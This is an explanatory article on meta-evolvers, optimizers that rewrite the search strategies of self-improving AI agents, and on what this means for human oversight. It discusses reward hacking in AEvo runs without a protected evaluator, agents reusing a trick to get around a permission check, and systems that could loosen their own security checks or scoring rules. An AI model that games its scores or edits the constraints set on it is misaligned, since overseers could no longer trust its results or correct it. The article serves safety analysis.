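# Meta-evolvers: optimizers that rewrite the rules of other optimizers, and the risk to oversight

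## The parts of a system that improves itself

A self-improving AI system changes its own instructions, tools or code, tests the changed version, and keeps the changes that score better. This was mostly theory for a long time, as Gong, Bi and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026). It became practical once language models could write and repair software. The working systems each have an agent that does the tasks, a process that revises the agent, a test that scores the revisions, and rules that people set for the whole system. A meta-evolver adds a part that revises the revision process.

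### An agent and the program that edits it

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can act, read the result and act again. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into the model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Engineers call the software around the model the harness.

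The harness can greatly affect how a model behaves. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews comparisons in which the same model ran inside different harnesses. The typical failure, such as quitting before testing the work or repeating a command that had already failed, depended on the harness rather than the model family. The number of tokens (the word-pieces by which providers meter a model's use) per solved task could differ tenfold. Because a harness consists of ordinary text and code, another program can edit it without retraining the model.

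That other program is an optimizer, a procedure that searches through options for one that scores well on some measure. Evolutionary search is an optimizer that makes variants of what it already has, tests them, keeps some, and starts again from those. Nobody needs to know beforehand why a variant would work. For a coding agent, the variants are edited prompts and tools, and the test is a set of programming tasks with automatic checks. The edits are seldom random, since a language model writes them after reading a record of what went wrong.

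### One round of improvement

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in detail. In one experiment, an agent running on the model MiniMax M2.5 worked through 64 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench-2.0. Its starting harness was deliberately bare, with only a short prompt, basic file and command-line tools, and a few one-line instructions. The researchers split the tasks into a held-in part, whose results the editing process could use, and a held-out part, which was hidden from it.

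At the start of a round, the agent attempts the tasks, and the benchmark's own checker marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The system then groups the held-in failures. Two failures belong together only if they match on what the checker rejected, which habit of the agent lay behind it, and how that habit contributed. Two runs that both timed out can therefore land in different groups and need different repairs.

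Next, the same model acts as the proposer. It reads the groups of failures, the list of harness parts it can edit, and a summary of earlier attempts, then drafts several small edits. Each edit comes with a note on the failure it targets and what it might break.

The system builds a separate version of the agent for each edit and runs every version on both parts of the task set. Write Δ_in for the change in the number of held-in tasks passed, and Δ_ho for the change on the held-out tasks. An edit passes only if

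Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is greater than 0.

An edit that gains ten tasks on one part but loses one on the other fails, even though the total went up. The system merges passing edits into the harness, and the next round starts from the merged harness. Rejected edits stay in a log.

Three edits survived in the MiniMax run. One told the agent to create a first version of the required output file early. Another corrected the format the agent used for images. The third turned on a rule that, after 50 tool messages, tells the agent it appears to be stuck and directs it to the smallest remaining piece of work. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9% overall and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out tasks.

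The second gain, on the held-out tasks, may be partly luck. The proposer never saw those tasks, but the admission rule used them in every round, so an edit that happened to score well on them was more likely to be kept. Zhang and colleagues also report that all nine of their combinations of model and benchmark improved on both parts, but much of that result was likely from the start because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. Luck is unlikely to explain the largest gains (one model went from 44.4% to 85.0% on a benchmark of everyday app tasks), but measuring how much of the improvement carries over would require a third set of tasks, unused until the end.

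### The same round in symbols

Gong and colleagues write a general round as three steps: generate candidate changes, select one, and update the system. The version below adapts theirs by adding the outer constraints, C, as a separate term. The letter Σ for the strategy comes from Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

Dₜ = Propose(Σ, Sₜ, Xₜ)

dₜ = Select(Σ, J, Dₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ with the change dₜ, if C admits dₜ; otherwise Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ

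Here t counts the rounds, Xₜ is the experience that the proposals draw on, Dₜ is the set of candidate changes, and dₜ is the selected candidate. The formula shows the simplest case; in Self-Harness, several edits can pass at once. The evolver is the process that carries out Σ.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the Self-Harness run |
|---|---|---|
| S | Task agent: the system that does the work | MiniMax M2.5 with its harness; only the harness changes |
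| Σ | Evolution strategy: how the evolver picks a starting version, proposes changes and chooses among results | Group the failures, draft several small edits, try each one |
| J | Evaluator: whatever scores the candidates | The benchmark's pass/fail checker |
| C | Outer constraints: rules that people set from outside the search | The admission rule, the list of editable parts, the log |

J and C do different jobs, but they are easy to confuse because one script may handle both in a small experiment. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use one quantity for how useful an update looks and another for whether it meets the conditions for adoption. They insist that evidence that an update is useful is not permission to adopt it.

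In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, an evolver proposed raising the number of turns an agent could take on a bug-fixing task from 12 to 18. The score on the development tasks jumped, but the score on a separate validation set fell and token use exceeded a cap of 110,000 per task, so the admission rule rejected the edit. An evolver that selected edits by development score would have kept it.

It is less clear how much the rule helped. A rival version, which had no such rule and rewrote the whole harness at once, solved 17 of 40 new tasks, while the version with the rule solved 16. The rival used nearly ten times as many tokens per task. The validation set had eight tasks, and the two versions also differed in how much code they changed at a time, so the experiment is much better evidence about token use than about accuracy.

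### Four kinds of outer constraint

C covers four kinds of rules: measurement, admission, reach, and record and reversal. All four appear in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Newer systems have long since passed that score, but the design is still a clear example.

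Measurement rules define success. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, success means solving SWE-bench tasks. Each new agent is tested on ten tasks, then on fifty more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents are tested on a total of 200. J is the scoring function, and a separate constraint forbids the agent from replacing it. To prevent such a replacement, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts in read-only storage outside the agent's working environment.

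The admission rule determines which changes are kept. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive if the agent's code runs and the agent can still edit a codebase, even if it scores poorly. At rounds 4 and 56 the new agent did worse than its parent, but both were ancestors of the best agent. Self-Harness would have discarded both. So the admission rule affects which agents a search can reach, regardless of how good its proposals are. Neither rule tests for safety. Self-Harness says that changes with higher stakes would need a stronger test than a steady pass rate.

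Reach covers what the system can access and how many resources it can use. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the host computer, with limited network access and a time limit on each run. It may edit only its own Python code. A token cap also limits reach. For systems that edit themselves, Shah and Kathrotia add that no version may give itself wider access to files, networks or other processes than its parent had.

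Limits like these hold only if software enforces them. In one method from the same bug-fixing experiment, the evolver could only write advice to the agent. The first line of that advice was a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change, but on tasks from an unfamiliar codebase, the share of runs that ended that way rose from 15% to 30%. The share fell to zero when code in another version of the harness prevented the agent from finishing until a test had run. Each group had only twenty tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the direction is clear enough.

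Record and reversal rules cover logs, saved versions, rollback and the means of halting a run. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every archived agent and its ancestry, so people can trace a change and go back to an earlier version. But if later versions have built on a bad change, deleting the original change leaves its effects in those versions. Gong and colleagues conclude that recovery has to include finding and rechecking the descendants.

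### What oversight requires

Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, stop it and reverse its changes. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) quotes the abilities that the article lists. Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

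Oversight does not require a person to approve every step. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the overseer as someone outside the ordinary chain of decisions who is prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene when necessary. On this account, a person who signs off every output without looking provides no meaningful oversight. Self-Harness promotes edits automatically, but it can still be overseen, provided that someone is watching and able to intervene.

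Each part of oversight depends on particular constraints. People need records to see what the system is doing. To judge a change, they need measurements and an admission rule that holds the change back until it has been judged. To stop the system, they need a working halt mechanism. Limits on the system's reach bound the damage before anyone uses that mechanism, and also keep the system from controlling it. To reverse a change, people need saved versions and a record of which version each one came from. A weakness in one part can undermine the others. A complete log is little help if the tests don't cover the behaviour that matters, and even a good test comes too late if the change is already live.

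### Three forms of improvement

The harm a bad change can do depends on how long it lasts and what it alters. Gong and colleagues distinguish three forms of improvement. In local improvement, a system revises its behaviour within one task and retains nothing afterwards. In persistent adaptation, the change carries over into later tasks. In recursive development, the system changes the procedure that generates, evaluates or accepts later changes.

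They illustrate the first two with two coding agents that find the same trick for getting around a permission check. The initial failure is the same, but one agent uses the trick once and forgets it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score, and applies it again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may also learn the trick. Gao and colleagues use the same distinction to define their field, counting an agent as self-evolving only if its updates have a lasting effect on how it acts.

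Self-Harness is a case of persistent adaptation. The harness changes from round to round, while the steps of the round and the admission rule stay as the researchers wrote them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because only part of Σ has moved inside S. The agent edits its own code, and that code does the editing in the next round. One improvement let its editing tool replace a single passage instead of a whole file, which also changed how the agent made later improvements. When the researchers kept the editing agent fixed, the gains tapered off quickly. But the agent could not change the procedures for picking parents and maintaining the archive.

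The difference matters for safety because it affects how far a change can spread. An unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it. If a system revises its procedure for admitting skills to skip the security check, the revision can affect many later skills, and tests that people designed for the old procedure may not cover what the new one produces. A meta-evolver works at this level because it edits Σ.

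## What a meta-evolver is and how it differs from other optimizers

A meta-evolver is an optimizer that changes an evolver's evolution strategy, Σ, and whose success depends on what that evolver then produces. A program that writes better task agents is an evolver, however good it is. It becomes a meta-evolver when it changes how the search for better agents works.

An agent can score well even if the policy for improving it produces weak successors. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) uses the term "meta-productivity" for the rate at which a branch of the search produces stronger descendants under its current improvement policy. An evolver that selects only by current score will keep building on a high-scoring branch even if its meta-productivity is low, whereas a meta-evolver can change the policy.

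### Hierarchical Self-Improvement

The word "meta-evolver" appears in Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, which describes a system with three layers. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, runs all three, and its weights never change. The bottom layer is a harness that lets the model play text-based games. The middle layer, the evolver, rewrites the harness. The top layer, the meta-evolver, rewrites the code that defines how the evolver works.

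In each round, the evolver picks an earlier version of the harness as its starting point and writes a hypothesis that includes the reason for the choice, a predicted improvement, and a result that would prove the idea wrong. It then edits the harness, tests the candidates, and saves several of them rather than only the top scorer, because later rounds may need other directions to build on.

The meta-evolver then revises the strategy. With one letter changed to avoid a clash, Zhou's update rule is

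Σₜ₊₁ = MetaEvolve(Gₜ ∪ Kₜ, Σₜ; M)

Here Gₜ is the record of saved harness versions, with their scores and notes on how they relate. Kₜ is the set of versions saved in the current round, and M is the model. The meta-evolver can also request summaries of past runs, for example to learn which ways of choosing a starting version tended to precede successful rounds.

Zhou lists four parts of Σ that the meta-evolver may edit:

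- seed selection, which picks the starting version and forms the hypothesis
- main evolution, which edits and tests the harness
- commit selection, which decides what to save for later rounds
- final version selection, which picks the harness to export when the search ends

The fourth item is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper describes final selection as a fixed stage that cannot evolve. This matters for safety because final selection determines which harness the search outputs, so a meta-evolver that can edit it has some control over something close to an admission rule.

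The edits Zhou reports are fairly modest. In Crafter, a survival game, the largest gains came from giving the model information the starting harness had left out, such as its rewards and inventory. The meta-evolver wrote this lesson into Σ so that later rounds would favour structured descriptions of the game over raw observations. On a set of puzzles, it raised the number of versions saved per round from one to three.

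The meta-evolver cannot edit its own program. The system loads that program from a template that no layer can change, and it rejects anything the meta-evolver tries to write outside the folder that holds the strategy. Zhou calls this fixed program the "frozen outer anchor" and says it is meant to keep self-modification from becoming unbounded. Zhou also argues that the layers should be separate because a single layer would make it impossible to tell the thing being improved from the procedure improving it. Neither argument involves human oversight.

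The anchor alone would not protect oversight, because a meta-evolver with a frozen program could still change what counts as success if it had access to the grading code. Zhou prevents this by also keeping the evaluator and the division of tasks into development and test sets outside every editable region.

### What the meta-evolver contributed

Zhou tested the system on BALROG, a benchmark of text-based games that require planning and exploration. Each search lasted five rounds. The model used extended reasoning when it edited code but not when it played, so the gains could not come from longer thinking during the games. The table gives average progress through each game, in per cent.

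| Game | Starting harness | Evolver only | Evolver and meta-evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 18.9 | 33.1 | 41.4 |

The ordinary evolver accounts for most of the improvement, 14.2 of the 22.5 points, and the meta-evolver adds the other 8.3. Neither helps on NLE, a very hard dungeon game in which the model makes so little progress that the scores provide almost no information to guide the search.

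In these five games, the search and the final test used the same tasks with fresh random layouts. Zhou also ran a stricter test on three groups of puzzles from another game, BabaIsAI, and kept some puzzles hidden until the end. The meta-evolver made little difference in this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores with and without it were 0.98 and 1.00 for the first group, 1.00 and 0.96 for the second, and 0.36 and 0.34 for the third. Scores in the first two groups were already near the maximum, so there was almost no room for improvement.

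The experiment shows that a meta-evolver can run and make sensible edits, but it is weak evidence about how much those edits help. Zhou followed a single line of descent in each search and then tested the finished harness repeatedly, which measures how consistently that harness plays. A second search might have found a better or worse one. The appendix also lists the meta-evolver as switched off for TextWorld, the game with the largest reported benefit from it. Without TextWorld, the average benefit falls from 8.3 points to 5.6. And in a five-round search, only the first four revisions of Σ can affect another round.

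### Other names

"Meta-evolver" is not a standard term. *EvoX* (2026) uses "meta-evolution" for evolving solutions together with the search strategies that generate them. *FreeEvolve* (2026) uses the same word for using completed runs to learn a written skill that guides the evolver. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a "meta-agent" edits the mechanism that controls later search. Gong and colleagues have no special name for such a system, but they call the part that generates changes the "updater" and say that any modification of it must be tracked as part of the evolving system.

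The names also cover different amounts of editing. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, write Ω for the whole "evolution mechanism" and describe its revision as

Ωₜ₊₁ = Γₜ(Sₜ, Ωₜ, τₜ)

where Γₜ is a revision process that the system generates itself, Sₜ is the whole system of agents and environment, and τₜ is the record of what they have done. Ω determines what can change, when, how and where it changes, and how to evaluate the result. It therefore combines the strategy with the evaluator and with some of the outer constraints. A system that revises Ω might only be finding a better way to choose parents, or it might be rewriting the test that it has to pass. Zong and colleagues warn that the risk of losing control is sharper when a system can alter which behaviours it rewards and preserves.

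### Editing the strategy and editing the constraints

For oversight, the most important question about a meta-evolver is whether it can edit only Σ or can also edit the outer constraints, C. In symbols, the two designs are

Σₜ₊₁ = Revise(Σₜ, Gₜ), with C fixed

(Σₜ₊₁, Cₜ₊₁) = Revise(Σₜ, Cₜ, Gₜ)

Suppose an evolver repairs software and every repair must pass a security check. A meta-evolver that can edit only Σ might have the evolver propose a hundred small repairs instead of ten large ones, but each would still have to pass the same check. A meta-evolver that can also edit C might exempt small repairs from the check because they rarely fail it.

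The first design isn't automatically safe. With a hundred repairs, a flawed one is more likely to get past an imperfect check, and human reviewers have more to read. But the check is still the one people chose, and they can improve it when they find a flaw. With the second design, people may discover that the check they were relying on no longer applies.

It takes some care to decide which rules belong in C. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a useful guide in the form of an adoption rule with three requirements:

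- the update improves at least one primary objective r by a minimum amount, δᵣ
- it lowers no protected capability r by more than a set tolerance, εᵣ
- it passes every mandatory check

The mandatory checks include tool permissions, limits on data access, resource ceilings and human approval. A high task score cannot make up for failing one of them. This suggests that a rule belongs in C if people want it to hold whatever the score.

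The tolerances also belong in C. The paper requires developers to fix them before the final evaluation. A system that could set εᵣ itself could make the limit on lost capability meaningless without deleting it.

Access to C can also be partial. A system might be able to shorten its own logs but not change the admission rule, so "can it edit C?" often needs a separate answer for each constraint.

### Tuning and meta-learning

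Optimizers that adjust other optimizers are much older than language models. In the late 1970s, Mercer and Sampson used one evolutionary algorithm to set the parameters of another, as *MetaDE* (Chen, Feng and Cheng, 2025) recounts. Researchers call such settings hyperparameters, and they call the search for good ones hyperparameter tuning or meta-optimization.

MetaDE applies the idea to differential evolution, an algorithm that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. One common version computes

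v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

where the three x's are existing candidates and F controls the size of the step. A second setting determines how much of v goes into the new candidate. MetaDE runs differential evolution on two levels. Each candidate on the upper level is a set of settings for the lower level, including a choice among several ways of mutating and combining candidates. The upper level scores these settings by how well the lower level performs with them.

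By the definition above, MetaDE is a meta-evolver, though a narrow one. It chooses from options that people wrote, and they can review the kinds of option before the search begins. A bad value of F can make a search slow or erratic, but it can't make an evolver skip a test. Zhou's meta-evolver writes program code, so nobody can list its possible strategies in advance.

In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn, typically by practising on many tasks and adjusting its learning procedure so that it picks up new tasks faster. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a meta-optimizer as any system whose task is optimization, and gives the example of a meta-learning system that tunes gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. A meta-evolver is a meta-optimizer in this broad sense, but the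 procedure it improves is an evolutionary search.

The prefix "meta" does not reliably indicate the level at which a program works. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes a "meta-learning algorithm" that updates an agent but stays fixed itself, as an ordinary evolver does. The paper contrasts this with a self-referential agent that also updates the meta-learning algorithm.

### Mesa-optimizers and nested alignment problems

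Despite the similar name, a mesa-optimizer is a product of training, whereas a meta-optimizer acts on the training process itself. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good model weights. The model it finds may itself be an optimizer, with an objective that nobody specified. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

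"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things. It would score perfectly in training with either objective, but would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. The inner alignment problem is making the model's objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what people want.

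Engineers build a meta-evolver deliberately and can read its strategy, which consists of text and code, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise unintentionally and its objective is encoded in a model's weights. If the model that runs a meta-evolver contained a mesa-optimizer, the hidden objective could influence the model's edits to the strategy. In a system like Zhou's, where one model runs every layer, the same hidden objective would be present in all of them.

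The blog post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* extends the argument to optimizers created by a mesa-optimizer. If the exit is always at position (10, 10) during training, the agent may learn to head for that position instead of the exit. It might then create a route-finding program that maximizes distance from the starting corner. Each objective is a reasonable stand-in for the one before it, but the last has little to do with finding an exit. The post argues that the danger is greatest for systems of moderate ability, because a weak system cannot create another optimizer and a very capable one could presumably give its optimizer the right objective.

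The post concluded that developers should avoid mesa-optimizers. Its author withdrew that advice in July 2023, calling the post confused and saying that the strategy now sounded like never building powerful AI. Commenters had objected that developers would build mesa-optimizers anyway, because models that perform optimization would be much more useful. One commenter proposed that alignment should be "hereditary", with each optimizer passing on the method for aligning the next.

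The idea of nested gaps still holds despite these objections, and it applies to meta-evolvers even if no mesa-optimizer exists. People have a goal, the evaluator measures something close to it, and the strategy often selects candidates for a full test using a signal that takes less compute. A meta-evolver can change that signal. If the new signal predicts the evaluator's scores poorly, the search may discard good agents before the evaluator tests them.

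### Reward hacking

A reward hacker gets a high score in a way that the scoring rule's designers did not intend, without changing the rule. For example, a coding agent might pass a set of tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Changing the tests would be reward tampering, which interferes with the measurement itself.

A meta-evolver can hack a reward without editing J or C. Suppose that scores depend partly on luck. A strategy that retests weak agents until one of them gets a high score will appear to find better agents than it does. Zhou's system reduces this problem by ranking candidates on

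r = μ − 0.5σ/√n

where μ is the average score, σ is the spread of the scores and n is the number of trials. A candidate with one lucky result among several poor ones has a large spread and so drops in the ranking.

A meta-evolver with permission to edit C can loosen a constraint without exploiting a loophole or breaking into anything. A monitor that checks for unauthorized access would therefore not flag the change.

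### The regress of meta-levels

A meta-evolver can improve the evolver, but people still have to design the meta-evolver. Another program could improve that design, and another could improve that program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that each added program only moves the fixed part up a level, so the series never ends.

Zhou ends it by freezing the top level. This is simple, but any weakness in that level's design remains for the whole search.

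Zhang and colleagues use self-reference instead. They combine the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes modifications into one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The program can improve its own way of making modifications and use the improved method for later ones, so it doesn't need a higher-level optimizer to improve that method.

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this self-rewriting as collapsing all later meta-levels into one.

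Self-reference removes the need for a separate editor to modify the editor, but the system still needs a way to decide whether an edited version is better. In the main hyperagent experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing parents fixed. If the evaluation could change too, something would have to establish that the new evaluation was an improvement, which would start the same regress with evaluators instead of editors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes work on this problem, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together.

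### Hard cases

A program that raises its own time limit once, to finish a task, has changed a constraint, but it isn't a meta-evolver because it hasn't altered a search procedure. Now suppose an evolver allows two minutes to test each candidate and a meta-evolver raises this to four. This is an edit to Σ if people have set a separate limit on the whole run that the system can't change. Without such a limit, the two-minute rule may be all that keeps resource use under control, and the same edit loosens a constraint. The classification therefore depends on what other limits exist as well as on the code being changed.

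A prompt optimizer that deletes a safety instruction is an ordinary evolver. The prompt is part of the task agent, S, and the optimizer has changed S without touching Σ. People may have thought of the instruction as an outer constraint, but they put it where the optimizer could edit it. A system therefore doesn't need a meta-level to remove a safety rule. A meta-evolver could do wider damage, for example by adding a general preference for short prompts to the strategy. Every later round would then favour agents with fewer instructions, including fewer safety instructions.

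Rules for choosing parents are harder to place, because some belong in Σ and others in C. In the main hyperagent experiments, versions are more likely to become parents if they perform well and have produced few working descendants so far. This rule is a way to search efficiently, so it belongs in Σ. A rule that no version may become a parent after failing a security test belongs in C. One function could easily contain both rules, and letting a meta-evolver edit that function to make the search faster would also let it remove the security rule. It is safer to apply the security rule first, in code that the meta-evolver can't reach, and then let the strategy choose among the remaining versions.

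Internal tests raise the same difficulty. *Organon* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, lets its agent revise parent selection and internal evaluation. If a separate test outside the agent's control determines what counts as success, the internal tests are only search tools and belong in Σ. Without a separate test, revising the internal tests changes the definition of success.

Finally, people may amend the rules on a system's advice. Formally, people made the decision and the system edited nothing, which is a reasonable description when they understand the proposal, check its likely effects and sometimes refuse. But if they approve every proposal without looking, the outcome is the same as if the system had write access to C. The problem gets worse if the system learns from which proposals succeed, because approval then becomes part of its score and the search will favour proposals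 that people accept, whether or not they are good.

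## How far existing systems let the rules be rewritten

Most working meta-evolvers can rewrite how they search but not the test that scores the results. How much else they can change varies widely. EvoX is at the narrow end, with a language model that edits only the strategy for reusing earlier solutions. Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement, which has a frozen top layer, is also near that end. AEvo, FreeEvolve and hyperagents open more of the loop to change, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets even the evaluator change, subject to an outside check. This order is rough, because a system can have wide freedom over one part of the loop and none over another.

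### Rewriting the search strategy

*EvoX* describes two loops. The inner loop works on a problem such as packing circles into a square or assigning AI models to graphics processors. At each step, the strategy Σ picks an earlier solution to modify and other solutions to show the language model as examples. It also decides whether to ask for a small refinement, a structural redesign or an unrestricted change. The model writes a new solution, the evaluator scores it, and the system adds it to a database.

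The outer loop checks progress after a fixed number of steps, W. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, a language model writes a new strategy. The model's prompt includes earlier strategies, their results, and a summary of the current solutions, which might show that the search keeps picking the same parent. The new strategy must pass a validity test before it replaces the old one. If repeated attempts fail, the old strategy stays. The solutions carry over in either case.

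EvoX judges a strategy by the progress made while it was in use:

q = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W

Here s_start and s_end are the best scores at the beginning and end of the window. The logarithm gives more weight to gains that start from a high score, where progress is usually harder. With W unchanged, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts about 45% more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

EvoX starts with a strategy that picks solutions at random. Even so, with a budget of 100 steps, it beat other open evolutionary systems on 96% of the mathematics and systems-engineering tasks. Its median score on 172 competitive programming problems was 75.5, against 56.2 for the best of the others. Some of the wins are tiny, such as its circle packing score of 2.636 against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind.

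The evaluator, the formula for q, the threshold, the validity test and the total budget all stay fixed, but a strategy can still earn credit by steering the search towards a flaw in the evaluator.

### Rewriting the mechanism around a protected evaluator

AEvo, the system in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, gives its meta-agent more to edit. The meta-agent is a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. It can rewrite the code of a search procedure or, if a general-purpose agent runs the search, that agent's goals, instructions, tools and notes. It also writes a plan that sets how many rounds to run and when to stop. The search then follows the plan, and the meta-agent reads the results before it edits again.

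In one search on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, for example, the first procedure rewrote whichever agent had the best score. The meta-agent changed this procedure to generate several answers and try them on each puzzle's worked examples. It then repaired a fault that had kept feedback from reaching the agent. When progress stalled, it dropped old feedback and had the search sample more varied ideas. This produced a stronger agent, but the meta-agent's last two changes made the results worse.

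AEvo averaged 47.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 53.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 36.0% and 44.3% for the best rival systems. It cost about three times as much to run, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

A harness around the search runs the evaluator and keeps the records. Agents can submit candidates but are not supposed to be able to read the evaluator's code, see hidden test material or write official scores. The meta-agent's instructions also forbid it to edit candidates or call the evaluator directly.

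The researchers removed this harness in three runs on another task, speeding up a program for a simulated processor. Two runs resulted in reward hacking and no valid result. The third reached 1,167 clock cycles, close to the full system's 1,138 (lower is better). Three runs with the harness but without the meta-agent's instruction file produced slower programs and no reward hacking. There were few runs, and the harness both organizes the search and protects the evaluator, so the experiment can't show which function prevented the hacking. It does show that reward hacking can arise quickly in a search without that protection.

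The isolation was also less complete than the description suggests. In the processor experiment, the inner agent's sandbox prevented it from writing to the main score database, so its scores went into a local database in its own workspace. After each session, the meta-agent copied those scores to the main database using a script printed in an appendix. The script includes a comment that inner agents must not run it, but the comment doesn't prevent them from doing so. Part of the measurement record was therefore in files that the agents could edit before it reached the main database, though this doesn't show that any agent altered a score.

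### Handing over the whole search

In EvoX and AEvo, surrounding software alternates between searching and revising the search. *FreeEvolve* removes that fixed schedule. It starts a coding agent once, and this agent, the evolver, decides which tasks to run, how often to repeat a measurement, which versions to pursue and when to finish. A text file called the evolution skill guides these decisions. The original file contains only general advice, such as keeping all the evidence and continuing from the best-supported version.

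Meta-evolution then improves the file. An outer evolver edits a copy of it and installs the copy in an inner evolver, which runs complete searches on fresh task agents. The outer evolver judges the edited file by the agents those searches produce. It follows a separate copy of the original advice, so its edits never change its own instructions. The inner searches can't include another round of meta-evolution, which limits the nesting to two levels.

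The researchers also ran EvoX and hyperagents on their four benchmarks. The table gives scores on hidden tasks, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Unimproved agent | EvoX | Hyperagents | FreeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 33.3 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 51.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 55.4 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzle games) | 61.0 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
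| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.9 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

This comparison favours FreeEvolve, which had 24 hours on a cluster of five machines, while the other methods stopped after five iterations without improvement. Each method also searched only once per benchmark, so a higher score could come from a lucky search rather than a better method.

A better test compared the evolved files with the original, using the same fresh agents and the same budget for each. The original file raised scores by 0.6 points on average, and the evolved files added another 6.9. But a file evolved on one benchmark could lower scores on another. The Terminal-Bench average was 81.4% with the original file, 76.5% with files evolved only on τ³-bench, and 74.3% with files evolved only on ARC-AGI-2.

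The evolver's freedom seems to matter. When it had to use the full task set for every test, its τ³-bench score fell from 47.1% to 39.1%, because the slower tests left it time for fewer decisions. But the model has to be good enough to use the freedom. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the evolver, the resulting agent did no better than the unimproved one.

The evolver can edit only the target that people declare, and can't change the goal, the evaluation rules or the resource limits. It is less clear whether the evolver controls which candidates are accepted. The ethics statement lists "separates candidate generation from acceptance" among the safeguards, but the method lets the evolver decide when to accept a candidate during the search. According to the same statement, the safeguards make the process easier to audit but don't make it safe for high-stakes use.

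### A program that edits its own editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit its own code, but people wrote the prompt used to analyze the record of a failed task and draft the next change. This works well enough for coding, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. It may fail in other domains because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

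In hyperagents, the procedure for choosing and making changes can also be edited, because it belongs to a meta agent that is part of the same program as the task agent. At first, the task agent makes only one call to a language model, and the meta agent has only a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The language model's weights stay fixed.

A round has four steps:

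1. The outer loop picks parents from an archive of earlier hyperagents.
2. Each parent's meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and writes a modified version of the whole program, including the meta agent.
3. The outer loop tests the new version on the tasks.
4. If the new version runs, it joins the archive.

If a later round picks that version as a parent, its rewritten meta agent makes the next change.

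The rule for picking parents gives agent i the weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − m))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is its score, m is the average of the three best scores, and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores exactly m and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores 0.1 higher but has one child gets about 0.37, so the search is more likely to try the weaker, unexplored agent.

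In the main experiment, hyperagents worked on two tasks in the same run. They predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and they wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used in training, for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
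| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over the customized Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but that system had the advantage of a fixed prompt that people had rewritten for the new tasks.

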